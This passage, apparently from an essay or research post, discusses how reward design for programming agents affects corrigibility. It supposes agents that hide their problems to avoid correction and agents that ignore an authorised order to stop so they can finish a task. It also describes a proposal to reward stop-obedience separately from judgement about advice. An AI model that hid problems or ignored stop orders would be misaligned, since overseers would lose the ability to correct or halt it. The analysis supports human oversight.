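Reinforcement learning could have a stronger effect, depending on the reward. Liu and colleagues give a smaller reward for a right answer after a hint than for an unaided one, but never a penalty. Penalising every episode in which a person had to step in would instead give the agent an incentive to avoid correction, perhaps by hiding its problems.

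Advice also differs from an order to stop. An agent should weigh a suggestion about which template to use, and reject it if the documentation shows that it is wrong. If an authorised person tells the agent to stop, it should stop even if it expects the task to go better otherwise. Rewarding the final result discourages this, because an agent that ignores the order and finishes the task earns the full reward. Software that weighs the value of each message, as in the experiments by Robinson and colleagues, could also ignore a supervisor's order if it treated the order as a suggestion.

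*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* proposes rewarding agents for following explicit guidance in the steps that follow. This would make agents less likely to ignore advice, but it could also make them more willing to follow mistaken advice. Developers could reduce that risk by rewarding agents for obeying orders to stop separately from rewarding good judgement about advice, which would require labelling the two kinds of message differently. APOLLO gives both the same tag, and nobody appears to have measured whether training on its episodes makes a model more or less likely to stop when a person tells it to.
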